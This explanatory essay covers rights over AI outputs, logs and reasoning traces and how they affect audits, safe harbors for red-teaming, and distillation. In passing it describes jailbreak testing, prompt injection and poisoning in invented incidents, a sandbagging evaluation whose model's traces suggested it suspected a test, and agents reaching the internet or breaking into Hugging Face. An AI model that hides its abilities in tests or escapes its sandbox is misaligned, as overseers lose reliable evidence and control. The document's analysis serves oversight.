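# Rights over AI outputs and logs, and what they mean for outside audits

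## AI records and the claims made on them

AI systems produce records as they work, known collectively as model-generated data. A chatbot's records include its answers. An AI agent, which acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment account, also leaves records of its intermediate reasoning and actions. Developers, business customers and individual users each claim parts of this data under contract, copyright, trade secret or privacy law. Outsiders who want to find out what a system did have to overcome those claims or use them, and people who work on AI oversight disagree about whether the claims mostly help or mostly hinder such investigations.

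### Four kinds of record

The output is whatever the system returns to its user, such as text, an image, code or a decision. The user has a copy, and the business that runs the application usually keeps one too. The developer of the underlying model, or the cloud company that hosts it, often keeps another for a while.

A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers. Developers often hide it or show users only a summary, so whoever runs the model holds the full text, if anyone stores it. Reasoning traces are valuable evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) links them to all three types of cause it considers: flaws in the system's design, conditions around it, and errors in how the agent handled its task. The paper cautions that the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the process that produced its answer.

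A log is a stored record of prompts, outputs, tool calls, times and system settings. An agent has several components, each with its own log, and different companies may hold these logs. The business that deploys the agent logs its own software and tools, while the model's host logs the requests that reach the model. Even a complete log can lack the fact needed to settle a dispute. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a tool history that shows an agent sent a message, but not which user request authorised the recipient or which company policy permitted the message.

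Derived data is what someone computes from outputs and logs, such as risk scores, classifications, usage statistics and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). It tends to stay with the company that computed it, and customers may not know it exists.

Much of this evidence disappears quickly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks it by how fast it decays. The contents of chip memory can vanish between one request and the next. The assembled context, meaning all the instructions and documents the model had when it answered, is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logged it. Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training data last longest. They often explain a failure best, but usually the developer holds them and the firm that first notices the harm cannot get them.

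### Five grounds of control

Copyright protects expression, not function, so it can cover source code or a long prompt that a person wrote. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) traces this limit to an 1879 US Supreme Court case, in which copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system gave no exclusive right to the system itself. Timestamps, tool calls and risk scores are mostly facts or functional data, so copyright protects them only weakly. Outputs look more like expression, but US courts deny copyright to purely AI-generated work, according to Terms.Law's *How do other AI platforms compare?* (2024, since updated).

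Trade secret law covers functional information. In the United States, it protects information that has economic value because it is secret, if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights, system prompts (a developer's or business's standing instructions to a model) and hidden reasoning traces could all qualify. The law does not stop a rival from discovering the same information independently or by reverse engineering. A developer can normally share a secret under a promise of confidentiality without losing protection, but publishing the secret ends that protection. A developer may therefore agree to an audit but object to what the auditor's report would make public.

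Contract goes further than either, because parties can agree on who controls data even when the law gives nobody a property right in it. Under OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement for businesses, the customer keeps its rights in its input and owns the output. OpenAI assigns its own rights in the output "if any", so it may be assigning nothing. The customer gains no intellectual property in the service, and may not reverse engineer it or, with limited exceptions, use outputs to build competing models. Each side must also keep the other's confidential information from third parties, except where the law requires disclosure. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* explicitly counted customer content as confidential. But a contract binds only its parties, and neither a regulator nor a shopper who complains about a retailer's chatbot has signed one with the laboratory behind it.

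McCabe, who spent twenty years negotiating technology contracts, argues that AI vendors gain control of derived data, meaning what their systems learn from customers, without ever claiming to own it. The vendor sells a service, so using it transfers nothing to the customer. The contract defines output as the content returned in response to a prompt, which excludes everything the system retains. Other clauses reserve all rights the contract does not grant and give the vendor any improvement, whoever contributed to it. Restrictions on use stop the customer from reconstructing the learning from the outputs. In McCabe's example, a bank tunes a fraud-detection platform with its own transactions and fraud labels, and when the contract ends, the vendor sells the improved model to the bank's competitors.

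The bank is hypothetical, though McCabe reports seeing such terms in financial services. The essay deals more with weights and embeddings than with logs, but the same drafting would plausibly leave risk scores and usage statistics with the vendor, since they are not output and no clause transfers them. Not every agreement follows this pattern. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises not to use customer content to improve its services unless the customer agrees. US appeals courts disagree about whether a contract may restore exclusive control over material that copyright law deliberately leaves free for anyone to use.

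Data protection law protects the people a record identifies, whoever owns the record. It can give them rights to see or erase their data, and it obliges companies to limit what they keep and who sees it. AI companies write these duties into their business contracts. OpenAI's services agreement, for instance, includes a data processing addendum (OpenAI, 2025). These duties can make faults harder to diagnose. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built test workflows in which an agent sometimes returned the wrong customer's records, then tested whether a repair program could fix the fault from a redacted trace. With the raw trace, the program succeeded in all 210 faulty cases. When ordinary pattern-matching redaction removed the identifiers, it succeeded in 140, and an attacker who decoded what remained could still single out the customer in 225 of 240 runs.

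A better export reported only whether the records belonged to the right customer. It allowed all 210 repairs and defeated that attack. An attacker who already knew how many rows each customer had could still identify customers from row counts in the trace, until the researchers removed those counts too. The identities were synthetic and the researchers designed the redaction for known formats, so real logs may leak in ways the test did not cover. Still, the result suggests that investigators can get useful evidence without seeing customers' names.

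Whoever runs the server can delete a log, edit it or decline to produce it, even without legal title to it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that monitoring tools usually collect an agent's traces inside the operator's own infrastructure, where an operator with something to hide could rewrite them before anyone else looks. It proposes that the service at the other end of each action sign a receipt. Retention policies also limit what anyone can claim, because they determine how long records exist. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default.

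### Who asks, and how far they can see

A third-party auditor is a person or body outside the developer that tests or examines a system, with or without the developer's consent. The auditor must determine how the system behaves in general and whether the developer's statements about it are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the audits it proposes as rigorous outside verification of such statements and evaluation against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". An auditor can often run a new test, but needs last quarter's logs to check a statement that a safety filter worked last quarter.

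To judge whether a company met its legal duties at the time, a regulator needs dated records of what the company's system did and what its staff knew. Regulators, unlike private auditors, can often compel a company to hand over records, but only those that exist, and the law may be vague about what a company must keep. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) compares US record-keeping rules for broker-dealers with the logging duties in the EU's AI Act and finds that neither settles whether a firm must preserve an agent's prompts, retrieved documents and reasoning as records.

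An incident investigator reconstructs what the system did during one harmful event, in what order, and why. The findings may be challenged in court, so the investigator must also show that nobody altered the evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun place auditing before deployment and forensics after harm. In practice the division is less strict, since Brundage and colleagues want audits to continue after release, with new reviews when serious incidents occur.

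Access determines what any of these people can conclude. With black-box access, they can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. With white-box access, they can inspect a model's weights and its internal activations, the numbers that pass through it as it computes. Logs fit best in a separate category, outside-the-box access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds for surrounding material: source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

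Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" to mean a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean logs, prompts and tool records without the model's weights. An auditor whose agreement promises grey-box access could therefore get either.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) separates access to the model from information about it. It adds time as a third quantity, because an evaluator with a few days cannot design and repeat tests the way one with a month can. The paper's scale runs from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. This scale suits the paper's subject, testing what a model is capable of, better than it suits an investigation. An investigator needs the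 logs to establish what a model did at a particular time, even though the weights may show what it could do.

### An invented example: the refund agent

In this invented case, a retailer builds a customer-service agent on a laboratory's model, which a cloud host runs on its own machines. The agent reads shoppers' messages, looks up orders, checks the refund policy and sends refund commands to a payment company. Over ten days it refunds 300 orders that nobody returned. The retailer notices five weeks later, when it closes its monthly accounts. The host deletes requests and reasoning traces after 30 days.

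Several explanations are possible. A shopper may have hidden an instruction to the agent in a message (prompt injection). An employee may have made a mistake when editing the policy document. The laboratory may have updated the model, or the order-lookup tool may have returned the wrong shopper's records.

| Record | Who holds it | Who can claim it, and on what ground |
|---|---|---|
| Refund decisions and messages to shoppers (output) | Shoppers; retailer; host for 30 days | Retailer (contract); shoppers (data protection) |
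| Shoppers' messages and order details (log) | Retailer; host for 30 days | Retailer (contract, possession); shoppers (data protection) |
| Retailer's standing instructions to the agent (log) | Retailer; host for 30 days | Retailer (trade secret, perhaps copyright) |
| Full reasoning trace | Host for 30 days; the retailer sees a summary | Laboratory (trade secret, contract); host (possession); shoppers it identifies (data protection) |
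| Order look-ups and refund commands (log) | Retailer | Retailer (possession, perhaps trade secret); shoppers (data protection) |
| Payment records (log) | Payment company; retailer | Payment company and retailer (possession, contract); shoppers (data protection) |
| Model version and settings for each request (log) | Host | Host (possession); laboratory (trade secret) |
| Misuse flags and usage statistics (derived data) | Host; laboratory in summary form | Host and laboratory (contract, possession) |
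| Retailer's fraud scores for shoppers (derived data) | Retailer | Retailer (trade secret, possession); shoppers (data protection) |

The retailer can test two of the explanations on its own. It can check its order log for a mismatch between shopper and records, and it can check old versions of the policy document, if it kept them, for a bad edit. To test for a change of model, it needs the host's version log and probably the laboratory's notes on the update. Prompt injection is harder to test for. The shoppers' messages may contain a planted instruction, but the full reasoning trace is the best evidence of whether the agent acted on it, and the host has already deleted the traces from all ten days.

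Ownership would not have helped much. Under a contract like OpenAI's, the retailer owns its output, but a trace it never received is hard to count as output. The same contract makes the retailer solely responsible for how it uses the outputs. Some of the material may belong to none of the main parties. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) provide that neither the user nor OpenAI owns content that an app connected to ChatGPT retrieves from an outside service, and a parcel carrier's tracking data could raise the same issue here. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would not reach the retailer either, because they leave out companies that only deploy other firms' models.

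Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a similar hypothetical, in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider, which has the weights and training data, links the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm, which has the logs and prompts, finds with medium confidence that the suspect document in its database does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator, which has only the outputs, reaches a low-confidence conclusion and then learns that the provider has since updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose these outcomes to illustrate their scheme, so the case is not evidence of how often investigations go this way. It does show that three competent teams can study the same incident and properly report different degrees of certainty.

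### Three positions

Some critics argue that developers' terms obstruct independent testing. A researcher who probes a model without permission risks a lawsuit or a suspended account, so these critics want safe harbors, meaning promises or rules that protect good-faith research.

Another argument is that confidentiality makes access possible, because developers will open their systems and internal records only to outsiders they can hold to secrecy. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose deep access under restrictive nondisclosure agreements, with summarised or redacted reports for the public.

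The remaining position is that possession matters more than legal ownership. Whoever runs the servers decides in practice whether a record survives and who sees it, so the remedy is to require operators to keep records and hand them over, regardless of who owns them under a contract.

People disagree about whether the terms legally bind anyone who matters. Critics of the terms think a clause can deter research even if no court ever enforces it. Defenders of confidentiality need their clauses to be enforceable, while people who think possession of the records matters more expect ownership clauses to change little either way.

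The critics expect a good deal from outsiders who are free to test public products, whereas Brundage and colleagues consider such testing valuable but insufficient. According to the possession argument, investigating a past incident requires the surviving record.

Auditors who get access by agreement may be less independent, because the developer can limit the scope of that access or hold a redaction right, which lets it remove information from a report before publication. Legally compelling developers to give access would remove the need for their permission. But this works only if companies keep usable records and hand them over when the law requires it, and a company that expects such a demand has a reason to keep fewer records.

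## The case that developers' terms obstruct independent testing

In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect outsiders who test their models in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) makes the full case for this protection. (Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its flaws.) It argues that companies write their terms of service to stop misuse, but that the same terms forbid outsiders from looking for most of the sensitive flaws. Only researchers selected by the companies have permission, so the companies in effect choose who checks their safety claims. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) warns that without outside research, AI companies "grade their own homework".

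Outside researchers have found many weaknesses in AI safeguards. Longpre and colleagues list studies showing that safeguards fail in languages with little training data, that software can generate text that defeats them, and that customers can remove them by training the model further through the company's own API (the interface through which other software sends requests to a model). Companies also publish results from their own tests, but rarely in enough detail for others to repeat them.

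### How a clause stops a test

Most prominent models answer only registered users, and nobody else sees the answers, whereas anyone can query a search engine or read the public posts on many social platforms. To register, a tester has to accept terms of service that bind them to a usage policy listing forbidden requests and outputs.

Testing a model for harmful outputs often has to break the developer's usage policy. To find out whether a model will write hate speech or explain how to build a weapon, a tester has to ask it to and try the tricks a determined user would try. If the model complies, the test also produces forbidden output, and consumer terms commonly make the user alone responsible for it.

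The developer may also suspend a tester's account. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, but one case is public. The artist Reid Southen, one of Longpre's co-authors, investigated whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, and the company repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

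The developer could also sue for breach of contract, and possibly under two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. The evidence that AI companies would use these laws against testers is indirect. Longpre and colleagues cite legal threats against security researchers, and OpenAI's argument, when the *New York Times* sued it for copyright infringement, that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking. Midjourney warned users in its terms that if their deliberate copyright infringement cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

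A research group that depends on an account for all its work has a lot to lose from one provocative test. According to Longpre and colleagues, many researchers wait for somebody else to go first and then copy the method. Some choose milder subjects, such as text instead of images, or share findings only with close contacts, so the public learns of flaws late. Most testing has focused on Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and test without an account, and on OpenAI's models, which are widely used and were often subject to lax enforcement.

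This deterrent effect is the hardest part of the argument to prove. The paper's evidence comes from informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues, and it acknowledges that this sample leaves out people who gave up or never started. It also cites more than a dozen published studies of attacks on models, so the terms did not stop such research. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the terms push researchers towards safer subjects and favour those with good connections. Companies' own access programmes may add to these effects. Some applicants never received an answer, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's staff helped.

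### What the clauses forbid

Four kinds of clause cause most of the difficulty for independent testers, and two recent surveys show how common they are. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) covers the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as of 6 November 2025. Two annotators answered 59 questions about each service, and a team member with experience of legal terms resolved their 86 disagreements. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) covers nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

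| What the clause forbids | A test it could stop | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards (jailbreaking) | Checking whether a filter holds against a determined user | Explicit in five of the six services that Pandit and colleagues read, all but Gemini |
| Reverse engineering | Working out a system's hidden instructions or filters from its answers | Explicit in the same five |
| Building competing products | Training a small model on a system's outputs in order to study it | Five of Abraham and Bucknall's nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI |
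| Benchmarking | Scoring a model and comparing the result with other models or with published figures | Explicit at one of the nine, Cohere |

Google may be less of an exception than it looks, because an appendix to *Terms of (Ab)Use* marks all six services as not allowing reverse engineering. Google's terms may have the same effect in less direct language.

Abraham and Bucknall report that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit it. The other five have competing-product clauses, which Abraham and Bucknall think could "plausibly extend" to benchmarking. They cite Anthropic's 2025 decision to cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, but OpenAI is a direct competitor. A university or an auditing firm that builds no models could reasonably conclude that the same clause doesn't prevent it from benchmarking. A cautious university lawyer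 might still advise against the test, which would be enough to support the critics' argument that the terms obstruct testing.

Pandit and colleagues examined the terms from a European consumer's perspective, and business customers may have other contracts, but several of the findings matter to testers. All six services could suspend or close an account for a violation, but none explained which violations would lead to which penalty. All except DeepSeek barred users from training models on outputs. Mistral's terms forbade customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it. Incident investigators often depend on such reports, and the clause did not distinguish private individuals from companies with a legal duty to report.

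### Matching a model to its safety report

To check a company's published safety results, an auditor has to know that the model now in use is the one the company tested. Abraham and Bucknall looked for a public way to confirm this at all nine companies and found none.

A company can change a system after release by retraining the model, editing its hidden instructions, replacing a filter or sending requests to a different version. Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a silent update if it materially alters what users see and the company does not disclose it. They scored the companies on 29 questions about topics including version names, change logs, retirement policies and safety reports, using only what an outsider can observe. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23.

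All nine companies give their models version names, and seven publish numerical safety results. Only Anthropic names the exact version it tested, and not for every result, because some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. No company gives outsiders a way to verify that the model, instructions and filters now in use match those in its safety report.

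OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for instance, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The company's API offers dated versions, such as one from 7 August 2025, but the report does not specify which of them produced the results. DeepSeek used the same name, deepseek-chat, for ten documented releases over nineteen months.

Suppose an auditor repeats a published test and the model refuses fewer dangerous requests than the company reported. The company's figures may have been wrong, the company may have changed the model or loosened a filter since, or the auditor may have tested a different version. An outside auditor cannot tell which explanation is right, and so cannot say whether the original figures were wrong. An incident investigator who does not know which version was running when the harm occurred cannot tell which safety results apply to it.

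The problem gets worse when people reach the same model through different services. Seven of the nine companies run both an API and a chatbot, and none of them discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. Microsoft's Azure cloud service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not, so identical requests can get different answers. Better labelling is possible, as the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents. An evaluator can use that code to confirm later that exactly the same model is running.

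One person scored the companies. A co-author checked whether the more than 270 entries of evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. Small differences in the ranking therefore deserve little weight. The finding that no company offers a match is more reliable, because a single counterexample would disprove it and Abraham and Bucknall searched current and archived documentation without finding one. However, they looked only at public information. A company may keep exact records of the version it tested and could show them to an auditor in private.

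### The request for a copyright exemption

Researchers have tried to remove one of the legal threats by seeking an exemption from section 1201. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but it may not cover tests for bias or other harms unrelated to security. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. The security company HackerOne and two policy groups asked the Office to widen the proposed exemption to cover other harmful outputs, and Klyman and other academics filed comments in support. Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research.

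The opponents included an association of app developers and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They said the request was too broad and its supporters had not shown which technical locks they needed to break. Some argued that the real obstacle was account agreements, which an exemption from copyright law could not override.

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights agreed that "contractual terms of service and their enforcement by the platforms" restricted AI security research. She called the research socially important but found that an exemption would not help, and she recommended that the Librarian of Congress deny it. The final rule followed her recommendation, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

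The critics did not get the exemption, but a federal office agreed with them that contracts hold back independent testing. The Office relied on comments and testimony from interested parties, so its finding adds authority to the researchers' accounts but provides no new measurement of how much research the terms prevent.

The ruling also had a practical benefit. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office clarified that common techniques, including jailbreak prompts, do not by themselves violate section 1201. Alger, the managing editor of Security Magazine, cautioned that other techniques might still violate it.

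Another round is now under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) lists deadlines of 24 August 2026 for petitions and 7 December 2026 for supporters' first comments. The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, but it is unclear from its overview whether any of them concerns AI research. A new petition would need evidence, which the last one lacked, that section 1201 itself stops researchers from doing their work.

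### Safe harbors

Companies wrote the contracts, so they can waive them. Longpre and colleagues ask them for two voluntary promises. The first is a legal safe harbor, under which a company promises not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting flaws. The company waives contract terms that conflict with such research and treats the research as authorised under the computer fraud law. If someone else sues the researcher, the company also makes it known that the research was done in good faith.

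In return, researchers must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith. When they reviewed seven developers in 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that power, so researchers could not be sure the promise would hold once they published something embarrassing. A company's promise also cannot protect anyone from prosecution. Asking an image generator for certain sexual content can be a crime whatever the purpose, so protecting some tests would require a government policy or a change in the law.

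The second promise is a technical safe harbor, which protects researchers' accounts. Without it, a company that had promised not to sue could still end a project by closing the researcher's account.

Companies had adopted parts of this by February 2025, but Klyman and colleagues found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI had extended its legal protection to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the original paper. Anthropic had started paying researchers for new jailbreaks that worked across high-risk subjects such as biological weapons. Cohere permitted deliberate attacks on its API if testers reported the flaws properly, but made no explicit legal promise. Abraham and Bucknall read Cohere's 2026 terms as still forbidding benchmarking, so a researcher allowed to attack a Cohere model might not have been allowed to compare its scores with a rival's.

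In July 2023, many large developers promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Klyman and colleagues judged their progress uneven and concluded that lawmakers should require safe harbors if companies would not adopt them voluntarily.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a narrower rule that would protect good-faith benchmarking for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, notify the company within a set period and have no commercial purpose. The last condition needs careful drafting, because many auditors charge for their work.

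Abraham and Bucknall combine their safe harbor with disclosure duties, because testers who have permission to run a test may still not know which version they are testing. A large change in a model's capabilities or refusals would require a new safety evaluation, and a measurable drift in its behaviour would require updated documentation. Companies would have to disclose changes to hidden instructions, filters or routing within a fixed time. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and expect companies to resist the cost. Companies could also tune their systems to the tests while behaviour changed in ways the tests didn't measure.

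### Bad actors posing as researchers

Someone who wanted help with a weapon or a fraud could claim to be doing research. The legal safe harbor proposed by Longpre and colleagues deals with this convincingly for lawsuits, because protection would depend on what a person did, which a court would examine afterwards. Anyone who concealed a flaw, took other people's data or broke the law would lose the protection, whatever they called themselves. Criminals are also unlikely to worry about breaching a contract, while research institutions often have lawyers or review boards who do. The present terms may therefore discourage honest testers more than dangerous ones.

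Account suspensions are a harder case because they can stop a series of dangerous requests before it succeeds, whereas a court reviewing the user's conduct months later cannot undo an answer already given. Longpre and colleagues accept that the main difficulty is telling researchers from malicious users, and suggest two ways to handle it. Universities, public bodies or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, give them traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, a company could keep suspending suspicious accounts but give reasons, hear appeals and reinstate people whose research proved genuine.

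Vetting favours people with an institution behind them, so an independent artist like Southen might struggle to find a sponsor. Longpre and colleagues also recognise that a company might accept only a few partners or leave out its critics. Appeals would let the company keep its defences, but a researcher could wait weeks for a decision, and by then the company might have changed the model.

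## The case that confidentiality makes access possible

Safe harbors protect people who test what a company already sells, but they do not require the company to share its logs, hidden reasoning traces or internal test results. Defenders of confidentiality argue that a company will share fewer of these records if it cannot control what happens to them afterward, so legally enforceable confidentiality agreements should give outsiders more access.

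The idea predates today's chatbots. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed giving auditors privileged, secured access to private information so they could check developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) used private user data as its example. A developer cannot publish such data, but an auditor can examine it and vouch for the developer's claim or release anonymised figures.

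The strongest version of this argument is that a company will show an auditor under contract things it would not publish. Rivals and criminals can read anything it publishes, but when it shares material confidentially, it has to worry only about what the auditor might do. Companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and potential buyers on this basis, as Brundage and colleagues point out. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside assessors sign nondisclosure agreements "to enable sharing of confidential, non-public information". Some of these assessors have tested unreleased models with fewer safeguards or read full reasoning traces, which ordinary customers cannot do.

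### How a trade secret survives an audit

Trade secret protection depends on taking reasonable steps to keep the information secret, so careless sharing can end it. If a developer emails its filter settings to an auditor without any agreement, the auditor may feel free to pass them on. A rival who obtains them could then argue that the developer took no reasonable steps and so has no secret left to protect. If the auditor first signs a confidentiality agreement, that counts as a reasonable step, and the developer keeps its protection and can sue if the auditor leaks the settings.

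The contract excerpts that OpenAI published follow this logic. In one, the duty of confidentiality generally ends two years after disclosure, but it lasts for as long as the information remains a trade secret. Without that exception, the auditor could publish a trade secret after two years even if it was still valuable. The auditor may disclose what a law or court order requires, but must try to obtain confidential treatment or a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and how they may use it.

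A developer's right to sue is worth less when the auditor is a small organisation that could never pay for the damage from leaking a leading model's weights. This is one reason to combine contracts with physical and technical barriers.

### Distillation and hidden reasoning

Reasoning traces are especially sensitive because a rival can train a model on them. In distillation, a "student" model trains on a "teacher" model's outputs for many questions. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes training the student to maximise log p(r, a | q), where q is a question, r is the teacher's reasoning trace and a is its answer. This is the logarithm of the probability that the student would produce the same trace and answer when given the question. Including r in the training data gives the student a worked solution to imitate as well as the teacher's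 conclusion.

Training one model on another's outputs need not take much material. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, including a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model.

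Developers also give safety reasons for hiding traces. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that a copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. The Forum has an interest in making this claim, but *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a research paper on defences against distillation, also cites evidence that distilled models often lose the original model's safety training. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), traces often hold more sensitive information than answers, including user data and the results of tool calls, and can reveal how a model decides what to refuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stopped providing raw reasoning in plain text through their APIs.

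Auditors lose important evidence as a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the evaluator Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Apollo gave the model information suggesting that high scores might lead developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on another task, so its answers gave little sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of the samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its reasoning traces contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment.

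A good score is weaker evidence of how a model behaves at other times if the model's reasoning indicates that it may be in a test. Apollo and another evaluator, METR, have had access to reasoning traces in OpenAI's evaluations since GPT-5. This access is probably the best evidence for the confidentiality argument, because a tester with an ordinary account would have seen the reassuring scores but not the reasoning that cast doubt on them.

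### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), that from at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

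The agencies call distillation a legitimate and useful technique. They object to its scale here, to companies' use of proxy services to evade regional restrictions, and to the breach of American companies' terms. They also list extracting reasoning as one of the methods.

China's Foreign Ministry urged Washington not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry replied that distillation is a common, technically neutral practice that US companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). Chinese officials had already defended it as a standard technique at talks in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

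So both governments accept distillation itself, but they disagree about whether these campaigns took place as alleged and whether such conduct amounts to theft. AsiaOne notes that distillation is not illegal, although it can breach OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses on competing products. The US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside better engineering, data and model design.

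The agencies describe copying through ordinary subscriptions, cloud services and proxies, not through auditors. Their allegations are therefore a much stronger reason to hide traces from the public than from a vetted auditor under contract. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because developers regularly try to recruit one another's researchers.

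Defences against distillation could mislead testers who have no agreement with the developer. The agencies advise companies to "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers. But the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that distillers' methods also have harmless uses, which makes detection difficult. An independent tester who sends thousands of hard questions and asks for step-by-step reasoning could easily look like a distiller, and could score altered answers without knowing it.

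*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* proposes a defence that rewrites the traces so that they keep their information but work less well as training material. Human judges and automatic comparisons supported the claim that the information survived. However, the paper treats models' frequent self-talk as having little reasoning content, and an auditor may want that self-talk when looking for signs that a model suspects it is being tested.

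The method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* alters the sentences that most influence the answer while keeping the text coherent. The altered text could mislead an investigator more than a missing trace would, because it looks genuine. An auditor with a contractual right to the original trace would not face this problem.

### Security and privacy

Logs can also expose customers, whose messages may contain medical details, passwords or business plans. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some technical information, and that an auditor who works for several developers could carry one company's secrets to another. Details of a company's safeguards, or of how it tests whether a model will help with weapons, could assist an attacker.

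Outside testing can go wrong. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a misconfigured environment in outside cybersecurity evaluations had let models reach the public internet. It linked the problem to the one behind its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform.

These are good reasons to control how an outsider sees a record, but they do not always justify withholding it. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, a repair program fixed every fault using an export that left out customers' identities. A company that can produce such an export has a weak privacy argument for refusing to share anything.

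### How controlled access would work

Auditors who need to inspect a model's weights could work in a secure room on the developer's premises or on monitored company devices. Brundage and colleagues borrow this idea from mergers, where a "clean team" studies confidential information but takes no part in decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest. The developer keeps every copy and can watch for leaks, so the auditor can see original records that the developer would never send out. However, working in a secure room doesn't let the auditor check whether the developer withheld anything.

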